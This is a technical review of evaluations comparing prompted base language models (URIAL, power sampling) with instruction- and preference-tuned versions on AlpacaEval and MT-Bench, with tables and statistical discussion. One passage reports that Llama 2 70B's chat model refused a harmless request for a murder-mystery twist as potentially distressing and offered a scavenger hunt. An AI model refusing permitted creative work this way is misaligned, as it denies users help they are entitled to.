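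Safety counts for a sixth of the overall score but accounts for most of the chat version's lead over Llama 2 7B with URIAL. The base checkpoint with URIAL scored 4.29 on safety, and the chat version scored 5.00. On the other five aspects, they averaged 4.34 and 4.36, and the base checkpoint led on helpfulness, 4.22 to 4.10. Safety also lowers the overall scores of base models prompted without examples. Llama 2 70B scored 1.50 on safety in that setting and averaged 3.70 on the other aspects.

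Answer length does not explain the Llama 2 70B result, since the prompted model averaged 171 words per answer and the chat model 258. Length may have helped the prompted Mistral 7B, whose answers averaged 186 words against 155 for the tuned version. URIAL's examples imitate ChatGPT and OpenAI models graded the answers, so any bias the judges had toward text in their own style would also have favoured the prompted models.

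A human comparison on 100 of the instructions agreed with the grades. For Mistral 7B, people preferred the URIAL answer in 20.0% of cases and the tuned model's answer in 8.9%. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. People therefore stated a preference in fewer than 30 cases for each pair of models, so chance could have produced either lead. The ties are more informative, since people saw no difference in 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama ones.

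The result did not depend on the particular examples. With a different set of three, Mistral 7B scored 4.64 instead of 4.63. Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with the renewable energy example alone. Using eight examples raised Llama 2 7B's safety grade to 4.97 but lowered its other five grades.

### Two answers in detail

Lin and colleagues present two cases in which the prompted base checkpoint did better. In one, they asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. The tuned Mistral 7B answered that it had not, while the base checkpoint with URIAL correctly answered that the company became Meta Platforms in October 2021.

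Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning can make a model forget facts from pretraining. A single wrong answer is weak evidence for that, since the tuned model might have responded correctly to a differently worded question. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier tests with answer keys, in which tuning LLaMA 13B on one instruction dataset lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3.

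In the other case, the user asked for an original twist for a murder mystery. Llama 2 70B's chat version refused, saying murder mysteries might distress people, and proposed a scavenger hunt instead. The base checkpoint with URIAL listed ten twists. GPT-4 gave the list full marks for helpfulness and depth, although half of the twists repeat the idea that the killer is someone the reader had taken for a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character.

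The chat model's refusal may not be due to its training alone. Lin and colleagues ran the model with Meta's recommended system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. This prompt heavily emphasizes avoiding harm, and the researchers acknowledge that such prompts can make a tuned model more cautious.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" does not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. According to the paper, coding, mathematics and agents that use tools may still need tuning. In its tests, the open models, including the prompted ones, were weak on coding and mathematics.

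### The replication on MT-Bench

Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' instructions came from MT-Bench. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used the whole benchmark and more models, including the base checkpoint of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to. They took many of the scores from URIAL's public code repository. Each cell below gives two grades out of 10, first for the base checkpoint with URIAL and then for the official tuned version.

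| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
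| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. URIAL led on the first turn for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the same two models for which it had beaten the tuned versions in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two papers' results therefore agree on single answers from these models. The MT-Bench comparison also covers second turns and newer models, and the tuned versions won on both. With only 80 questions, leads of about 0.2 points in either direction are weak evidence, but a lead of more than two points, as for Llama 3 70B, is not in doubt.

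From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the base model's first-turn score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned model's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. This could be because Meta's tuning improved or because URIAL suits the newer base checkpoints less well.

The GPT-4 results suggest that the prompt is at least part of the problem. With URIAL, GPT-4's base checkpoint scored highest of the nine base checkpoints in mathematics and reasoning but lowest in the humanities, with 5.93 compared with 8.08 for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned less about the humanities in pretraining than a small Llama model, so the prompt probably failed to bring out what it could do. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models, and point out that many of these models did not exist when Lin and colleagues chose URIAL's examples.

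For Llama 3 70B, the differences were largest in coding, mathematics and extracting information from a text, at about 3.5 points each. The tuned version led by only about one point in science questions.

### Second turns

Each URIAL example ends after one answer, so the prompt contains no example of a continued conversation. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 5.68 on the second turn with no prompt and 5.55 with the three examples, and adding more one-answer examples lowered the score further.

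Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each example. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44 and its first-turn score slightly. With three more two-turn examples under a separate heading, Llama's average reached 6.97, compared with 6.13 for the original prompt and 8.00 for the tuned version. The same change raised Mistral 7B v0.2 from 6.27 to 6.76, compared with 7.64 for its tuned version. Better examples closed a little under half of the gap for Llama and about a third for Mistral.

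### Decoding settings

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one according to the decoding settings. At a temperature of 1, the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens more strongly, and at a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens from the draw, and a repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared.

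Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for every model and a repetition penalty for base checkpoints only. MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by topic and applies no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that these settings greatly affect base checkpoints' scores. With URIAL's settings but none of its examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, not far below its 7.00 with the examples.

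Without examples, the base checkpoint's score varied sharply with the sampling settings, especially the temperature. With URIAL, it dropped only when the temperature was 1 and no tokens were excluded. The tuned version did about equally well at every setting. Random sampling occasionally produces an unlikely token, and a base checkpoint then continues from the mistake. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even random sampling gives good text. Comparing the models at a temperature of 1 therefore puts the base checkpoint at a disadvantage that a simple change of settings would reduce.

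Decoding does not account for all of URIAL's gains. Lin and colleagues also used a temperature of 0 in their tests without examples, and adding the prompt still raised Llama 2 70B's score from 3.33 to 4.74.

A passable answer can earn a 6 on MT-Bench and still lose to GPT-4 Turbo's answer on AlpacaEval, so a model with a fair MT-Bench grade can also have a very low AlpacaEval score. Without examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B had length-controlled win rates of about 3%, even with the favourable settings. URIAL raised these to about 8% and 7%, and ten examples from SkillMix, a dataset of high-quality instructions and answers, raised both to about 15%.

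### What the examples contribute

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Removing the general instructions made no clear difference. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.99 on the first turn with the full examples and 6.94 with only the answers. With only the questions it scored 5.90, lower than with no examples (6.52). Pairing each question with an answer to a different kind of question lowered the score to 4.13. The model seems to pick up the form of a good answer from the examples, and mismatched pairs seem to give it the wrong pattern.

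First-turn scores rose with the first 10 to 30 SkillMix examples and then levelled off. The researchers also tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example and kept the one that scored best on MT-Bench. Adding three examples this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, not far from the tuned version's 8.27. They chose these examples using the test questions, so the gain is probably too optimistic. On AlpacaEval, the same prompt raised the length-controlled win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

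Another experiment compared putting SkillMix examples in the prompt with training on the same number of examples. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On second turns, training scored higher for both models.

Whether a prompted base checkpoint beats a tuned model depends on how much tuning the tuned model has had. A base model with a good prompt can match a lightly instruction-tuned model on single questions, but the official versions of recent models have had far more training than that.

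For a fair comparison, each model needs a prompt that suits it, rather than the same prompt for both. The URIAL prompt lowered the first-turn score of the tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48.

Few direct tests of this kind cover newer families. Base checkpoints such as Olmo 3 are pretrained partly on instruction data, which should make a short prompt more effective, but their developers also tune them more heavily. In *P-Aligner* (2025), a model prompted with URIAL won between 5% and 23% of its comparisons with GPT-4o on each of four test sets. GPT-4o is not a tuned version of that model, so the result shows only that a prompted model can still be far behind a strong assistant.

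### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, kept the prompt unchanged and changed how the output is chosen. They started from the distribution sharpening theory of reinforcement learning, which holds that training mainly shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. If so, favouring the base model's likely answers more strongly should give similar results without that training.

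Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole answers from a sharpened version of the model's distribution:

π(x) ∝ p(x)^α

Here p(x) is the probability the model gives to a complete answer x, α is a number greater than 1, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Karan and Du used α = 4, so if one answer is twice as likely as another under the original model, it is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely as the other under the sharpened distribution.

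Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time, without regard to what can follow. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with an invented model that writes only two tokens, each either a or b. The sequence aa has probability 0, ab has 0.40, and ba and bb have 0.25 each. With α = 2, the weights for the first token are:

| First token | Original model | Low temperature | Power sampling |
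|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 + 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.00² + 0.40² = 0.160 |
| b | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.50² = 0.250 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 |

Low temperature adds up the possible continuations and then squares the sum, so it picks b about 61% of the time. Power sampling squares each complete sequence first, so it picks a about 56% of the time, because a leads to the single most likely sequence. (The four probabilities in the example add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but rescaling them would not change either result.)

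A second toy example, from *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), shows why this could improve answers. A model has to work out 2 + 2. It starts by guessing with probability 0.6 or by planning with probability 0.4, and it is right 55% of the time when it guesses and 95% when it plans. Ordinary sampling therefore gives the correct answer 71% of the time. With α = 4, low temperature makes guessing even more common and raises accuracy to about 74%, while power sampling raises it to about 86% because it favours the most likely complete sequence, which is the planned, correct answer.

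### The resampling step

Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution directly, because that would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything from that position on.
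3. The program accepts the new version or keeps the old one, according to the rule below.
4. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block. Later rewrites can still start at any earlier position.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

A = min( 1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)] )

where q(new | old) is the probability of getting the new version when rewriting the old one, and q(old | new) is the reverse. Without the q terms, versions that the rewriting step happens to produce often would appear too often in the results. A rewrite that makes the whole answer much more likely usually replaces the old one, and a less likely rewrite sometimes does. With enough repetitions, the results would follow the sharpened distribution exactly.

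This process uses no judge, reward model or answer key, but it requires extra computation. Karan and Du estimate that, for mathematics answers averaging 679 tokens, the model generates 8.84 times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling.

### Power sampling on AlpacaEval

Karan and Du mostly tested mathematics, code and science questions, but also ran AlpacaEval. They compared against models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on mathematics problems with known answers. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates in percent.

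| Starting checkpoint | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 14.82 | 18.15 | 17.65 | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat the GRPO version for all three models, by between 0.5 and 1 point. The standard error of a win rate near 8% is about one point, so none of these leads is convincing alone, but the three together are slightly stronger evidence. Karan and Du also used a higher temperature for the rewrites on AlpacaEval than on the other tests because it improved the results, which may have given power sampling a slight advantage.

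The absolute scores are low. With a score of 8.59%, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than nine in ten comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after length control. Its gain from 7.05% is also much smaller than the one Zhao and colleagues got by putting ten examples in the prompt, although they used other models.

The GRPO stage rewarded the comparison models for correct mathematics rather than for responses people prefer, and most AlpacaEval prompts are not about mathematics. The result suggests that sampling can do as well as mathematics training on general requests, but not that it can match a model trained on human preferences.

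The highest scores in the table come from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which Karan and Du list among their base models although, as its name indicates, Microsoft had already tuned it to follow instructions. Lowering the temperature gave this model a better AlpacaEval score than power sampling did, with no extra compute, but it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05% to 5.29%.

### When likelier answers are better answers

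Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out when more sharpening helps. Let P be the probability of a correct answer to a given question. They proved that the rate at which P changes as α increases is

dP/dα = Cov( correctness, log p(x) )

If correct answers tend to be more likely than incorrect ones under the current sharpened distribution, the covariance on the right is positive and more sharpening helps. If incorrect answers tend to be more likely, sharpening makes the results worse. Both cases occurred in a test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 mathematics problems. Accuracy was highest at α = 16 for one problem, while another already reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. Using α = 4 for every problem lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points compared with the best setting for each.

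The same formula holds if a judge's score replaces correctness. Power sampling should therefore raise a preference score only to the extent that judges prefer likelier answers. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) provides some evidence on this by measuring, across 5,120 pairs of answers, how often a model's own probabilities rank a pair in the same order as a reference preference.

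| Qwen2.5 size | Base checkpoint | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| 1.5B | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| 3B | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| 7B | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The base checkpoints agree with the reference more often than chance, and the larger ones agree more often than the smaller ones. This is consistent with a modest benefit from sharpening. But the 7B base checkpoint disagrees with the reference on about a quarter of the pairs, and the tuned version does better at every size. The measure does not involve generating answers, so it cannot show which version would win on AlpacaEval.

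Researchers also dispute whether power sampling works for the reason Karan and Du give. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that Karan and Du's procedure does not get close to the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high values of α, it accepts almost no rewrites except those likelier than the current version, and soon gets stuck on one version.

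Talwar and colleagues then tried a simpler method that generates several answers in parallel and periodically keeps only the most likely partial answers. It reproduced most of the gains of a related sampler with the same target. They also trained a model to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, but its gains over low-temperature sampling were inconsistent across models and tasks. They conclude that these methods help by finding likely answers, and that matching the exact distribution matters little.

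Ji and colleagues got weaker results from a similar shortcut. When they generated 32 complete answers and kept the most likely one, Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.0% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 70.6% using Karan and Du's sampler. The two findings are compatible because discarding unlikely answers halfway leaves more computation for the promising ones.

Ji and colleagues also developed a faster version of power sampling, which looks ahead to estimate how promising each continuation is. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5 and solved slightly more problems. When they applied it to a model already trained with GRPO, accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had already produced much of the sharpening.

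Xiao, Talwar, Ji and their colleagues tested their samplers on mathematics, code or science questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. Their results are relevant to the method in general, but Karan and Du's small lead on AlpacaEval remains unreplicated.

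## The same model before and after preference tuning

An official chat model differs from its base checkpoint by several rounds of training, and outsiders can rarely tell which round changed a score. A cleaner test is to train one checkpoint on preference data and score it before and after with the same prompts, opponent and judge. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the added training.

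Researchers who propose new preference-tuning methods publish many comparisons of the same model before and after tuning. In most of them, the starting checkpoint has already had instruction tuning, so a lower score after preference tuning does not mean that a base checkpoint beat an assistant.

### Eight methods on one small model

In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) tested DPO and seven related methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The eight methods learn from the same kind of preference pairs but use different training losses. Each version of the model answered AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under the same system prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, the baseline in the benchmark's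 first version.

| Version | Raw win rate | Change | LC win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 32.92% | – | 16.39% | – |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02% | +3.10 | 17.07% | +0.68 |
| AOT | 35.92% | +3.00 | 14.96% | −1.43 |
| DPO-hinge | 34.60% | +1.68 | 16.37% | −0.02 |
| DPO | 34.41% | +1.49 | 15.02% | −1.37 |
| APO-hinge-Softplus | 34.10% | +1.18 | 12.67% | −3.72 |
| APO | 34.02% | +1.10 | 15.68% | −0.71 |
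| EXO | 31.22% | −1.70 | 13.15% | −3.24 |
| Margin-σ | 31.11% | −1.81 | 13.91% | −2.48 |

Six of the eight methods raised the raw win rate, but only APO-hinge-zero raised the length-controlled (LC) rate. DPO-hinge left the LC rate unchanged, and the remaining six methods lowered it. EXO and margin-σ also lowered the raw rate, so the length correction alone does not explain their poor results.

Yao and colleagues think that small models learn "longer answers are better" more easily than they learn what makes an answer good. That would explain why DPO and AOT raised one score and lowered the other. They credit APO-hinge-zero's LC result to its loss, which drops to zero for a pair once the model separates the two answers by a set margin. If the preferred answer is the longer one in the easy pairs, those pairs stop affecting training early, leaving pairs where length does not help. But they also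 found that their model rarely reached the margin at the setting they used, so few pairs can have dropped out.

### What 805 prompts can show

The standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is about

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

This calculation treats each verdict as a win or a loss. A judge that returns probabilities gives a slightly smaller error. A comparison of two models must account for the error in both scores. The table shows how large a difference must be to meet the usual 95% standard, first if the two models' results are independent and then if they have a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because both models answer the same instructions and are compared with the same opponent's answers.

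| Win rate | Standard error | Difference needed, independent | Difference needed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 33% | 1.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 9% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Every raw change in the Qwen experiment is smaller than 3.2 points. If the LC rate has a similar error, only the drops for APO-hinge-Softplus, EXO and perhaps margin-σ are hard to explain by chance.

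All eight changes in LC score are measured from the same starting score, so the seven drops are not independent evidence of a decline. If that starting score was one point too high by chance, three methods raised the LC rate instead of one. Halving the margins of error in the table would take about 3,200 prompts.

### Larger models usually gain

Larger models, by contrast, mostly score higher after preference tuning. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports results for nine methods on each of four starting checkpoints with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All 36 tuned models beat their starting checkpoints on AlpacaEval's raw and LC win rates and on Arena-Hard. The table gives LC win rates.

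| Starting checkpoint | Before | Lowest of nine methods | DPO | SimPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 17.1% | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 26.0% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | 48.7% | 56.2% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 74.0% |

Despite its name, the "Llama-3-Base" model had already been instruction-tuned. SimPO works like DPO but uses the model's average probability per token, without comparing it to the starting checkpoint's. GAPO, the researchers' own method, puts less emphasis on pairs whose ranking would reverse after a small change in the model's weights.

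DPO's gains range from 9.7 to 21.7 points, well above what sampling error could produce. The gains from preference tuning also don't depend on one lucky training run. In three more runs on Mistral, GAPO averaged 34.5% and SimPO 31.4%, slightly below the figures in the table but at least 14 points above the starting checkpoint.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports a similar LC rate of 41.8% for Llama-3-Instruct after DPO. For Gemma, both papers report 70.4 and 66.9, but with the raw and LC labels swapped. This suggests that both reuse one earlier result, so the second paper does not independently confirm the Gemma gain.

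Published scores for tuned models are often the best of several settings. *SP^2DPO* (2026) tries three strength settings for DPO and keeps the one with the highest LC rate. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports the best of 16 combinations of settings for each method. If 16 equally good models each had an independent error of 1.7 points, the best would score about 3 points above their average. The actual bias is smaller because the models are scored on the same prompts, so their errors are not independent. It is too small to explain gains of ten points or more, but it could easily put one tuning method ahead of another.

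### The choice of opponent

The size of a gain also depends on which model provides the opposing answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) scores the same tuned models on both versions of AlpacaEval. After a form of DPO that adjusts for answer length, Mistral-7B-Instruct won 94.3% of its comparisons on the first version, against text-davinci-003, and 18.2% on the second, against GPT-4 Turbo. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 91.3% and 31.8%. Mistral leads by 3 points against the older opponent but trails by nearly 14 against the newer one. The two versions normally use different judges too, so the change of opponent may not be the only cause of this reversal.

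Another option is to compare the tuned model directly with its starting checkpoint. A win rate below 50% then means the judge preferred the checkpoint more often.

This gives a more sensitive test for the same number of prompts. Under a Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement δ in a model's strength raises its win rate by about δ · p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard error gives

δ · √( n · p(1 − p) )

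With 805 prompts, this is 14.2δ for a direct comparison near 50%. For a model that wins 9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, it is 8.1δ, which falls to 5.7δ because researchers must subtract one uncertain win rate from another. The direct comparison is therefore about two and a half times as sensitive, or somewhat less if the two win rates are correlated.

However, a direct win rate does not show how good either model is. A model can beat a very poor starting checkpoint 90% of the time and still be poor. Direct win rates also can't be compared between models that started from different checkpoints.

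Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) used this design with real base checkpoints in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They trained pretrained models directly on ranked answers, with no instruction tuning first, and compared each with its base checkpoint on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers, and the win rates are raw. In the table, the two f-RPO methods are their own, and PL-DPO extends DPO to rankings of more than two answers.

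| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| PL-DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

Only PL-DPO on Llama 8B fell below 50%, and by less than one standard error, so it effectively tied with its base checkpoint. The training was light, with one pass over 1,675 prompts and updates to only a small set of added weights. The tie most likely occurred because this training changed the larger Llama's answers very little. The tie does not show that the base checkpoint was already a good assistant.

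### How hard to train

The strength of training may explain much of the disagreement between studies. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

loss = −log logistic( β · m )

where m is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The setting β controls how far the model can move from its starting checkpoint. To bring β · m to 1, training must push m to 10 if β is 0.1, but to 100 if β is 0.01. A smaller β therefore allows a larger change.

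*LSC-DPO* (2026) shows how much this one setting affects AlpacaEval scores after DPO:

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Raw win rate | 17.7% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

A researcher who tried only β = 0.1 would get less than half the LC rate that β = 0.01 gives. So when a tuned model fails to improve on its starting checkpoint, the reason may simply be that β was too high and kept the model too close to that checkpoint.

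Training can also be too aggressive. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, at four model sizes. They measured LC win rates directly against the instruction-tuned checkpoints from which training started, and averaged the results from two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The learning rate in the table controls the size of each update to the weights.

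| Starting checkpoint | DPO learning rate | Best DPO win rate | Best MMPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.0005 | 16.3% | 68.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.00005 | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0005 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00001 | 64.5% | 63.4% |

For the smallest model, the judges preferred the starting checkpoint to the best DPO version in more than 80% of comparisons. This loss is too large to be explained by sampling error. MMPO started from the same checkpoint, used the same preference pairs, and won 68.1% of its comparisons, so neither the model's size nor the data made a loss inevitable.

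DPO did badly at the two sizes where its learning rate was 0.0005, which is 10 to 50 times the rate at the other two. Najafi and Fyshe chose the rates by checking how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly. That check doesn't use any answers the model writes, so it could easily favour a rate that makes those answers worse. MMPO tolerated the high rate, which may be its main advantage here.

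More training also erased some gains. With β = 0.01, the 360M model's win rate was 71.8% after one pass through the data and 53.2% after five. The 1B model's win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8%.

Najafi and Fyshe also recorded average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The next table compares the DPO version with the highest win rate and the one with the highest accuracy, across all values of β and all five passes.

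| Starting checkpoint | Highest win rate | Accuracy of that version | Highest accuracy | Win rate of that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 32.8% | 33.1% | 6.2% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 35.0% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 64.0% |

For the 360M model, choosing the version with the higher win rate raises win rate by almost 15 points and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. For the 8B model, the same choice raises win rate by half a point and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. The 1B version with the best accuracy loses slightly to its starting checkpoint. Whether a paper reports a gain or a loss can therefore depend on which score it used to pick the final model.

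The trade-off varies with the tuning method. In Cho and colleagues' results for Mistral, the DPO variant α-DPO had a higher LC rate than DPO itself (32.3% against 26.8%) but a much lower score on GSM8K's mathematics problems (29.3% against 41.8%). GAPO had a higher LC rate than both and scored 40.3% on GSM8K.

### Size, data and judge

The clearest losses come from models with a billion parameters or fewer, and the most consistent gains from models with 7 to 9 billion. Preference tuning seems to damage small models more easily, but it also helped the 360M model a lot.

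The source of the preference data matters because judges that favor longer answers can pass on that bias through their labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares labels from GPT-4o with a rule that prefers the larger model's answer. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer, which the paper gives as the likely reason for a low length-controlled score on AlpacaEval.

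Random labelling errors are a less likely cause of a reversal. When Cho and colleagues flipped a fifth of Mistral's training labels, SimPO's LC rate fell from 32.1% to 25.1%, still 8 points above the starting checkpoint. A consistent bias towards long answers fits the Qwen results better, since it could raise the raw rate while lowering the LC rate. Yao and colleagues do not name their preference data, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

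The judge is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower scores. With GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku as judges, the smallest DPO model scored far below its starting checkpoint and the smallest MMPO model scored far above it. The Qwen experiment, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, also produced both higher and lower scores.

### Self-play and code

Preference scores can also fall when training has another goal. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train a model on questions written by the model or a copy of it. R-Zero treats the model's most common answer as correct, which suits questions with one right answer, such as those in mathematics. G-Zero has the model answer each question with and without a hint, then uses DPO to favour the answer written with the hint. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with a large Qwen3 model as judge.

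| Version | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.94% | 24.12% |
| R-Zero | 8.04% | 21.74% |
| G-Zero, one round | 9.07% | 23.88% |
| G-Zero, two rounds | 8.47% | 27.86% |

R-Zero lowered both scores, but it is not preference tuning, and sampling error could explain both drops. G-Zero does use preference tuning, and after two rounds it also left Qwen half a point below its base checkpoint, a drop too small to be meaningful. Llama's 3.7-point gain is borderline.

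Whether training started from a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model made a large difference in a study of programming. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, trained both versions of five models. They built pairs from each model's own programs, preferring one that passed its tests to one that failed. They first trained each model on the preferred programs with supervised learning, then used DPO.

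On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the pretrained Llama 3 8B improved from 61 solved problems to 87. The instruction-tuned version fell from 100 to 95 after the supervised stage, then to 92 after DPO. The loss of eight problems could be chance, unlike the gain of 26. The pretrained model improved more because it had more to learn, but it still solved fewer problems than the original instruction-tuned version.

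HumanEval runs the programs and does not measure preference. Sivapiran and Uddin also used CODAL, in which a model judge rates code out of 10 for qualities such as readability and style. DPO with training pairs built for those qualities raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score from 5.42 to 6.53. The scores of three other instruction-tuned models changed by 0.03 or less.

The fifth, CodeLlama 7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.44, below its pretrained version's 0.48. Here an aligned model did score below its base checkpoint with a model judge, but scores this close to zero mean that the judge rated both versions' answers as poor.

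### Gains outside the training domain

AlpacaEval covers general requests, while preference data may come from a narrower domain. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tuned pretrained models on preferences in one domain and tested them in another. In one experiment, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and were then tested on summarising news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

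| Version | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised training on Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

DPO raised the base checkpoint's win rate by 44.9 points on Reddit posts and 42.1 points on news, so nearly all of its improvement carried over to news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises, because its win rate is 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit posts, while GRPO's is only 3.8 points lower. But the base checkpoint's win rate was already 29.0 points lower on news.

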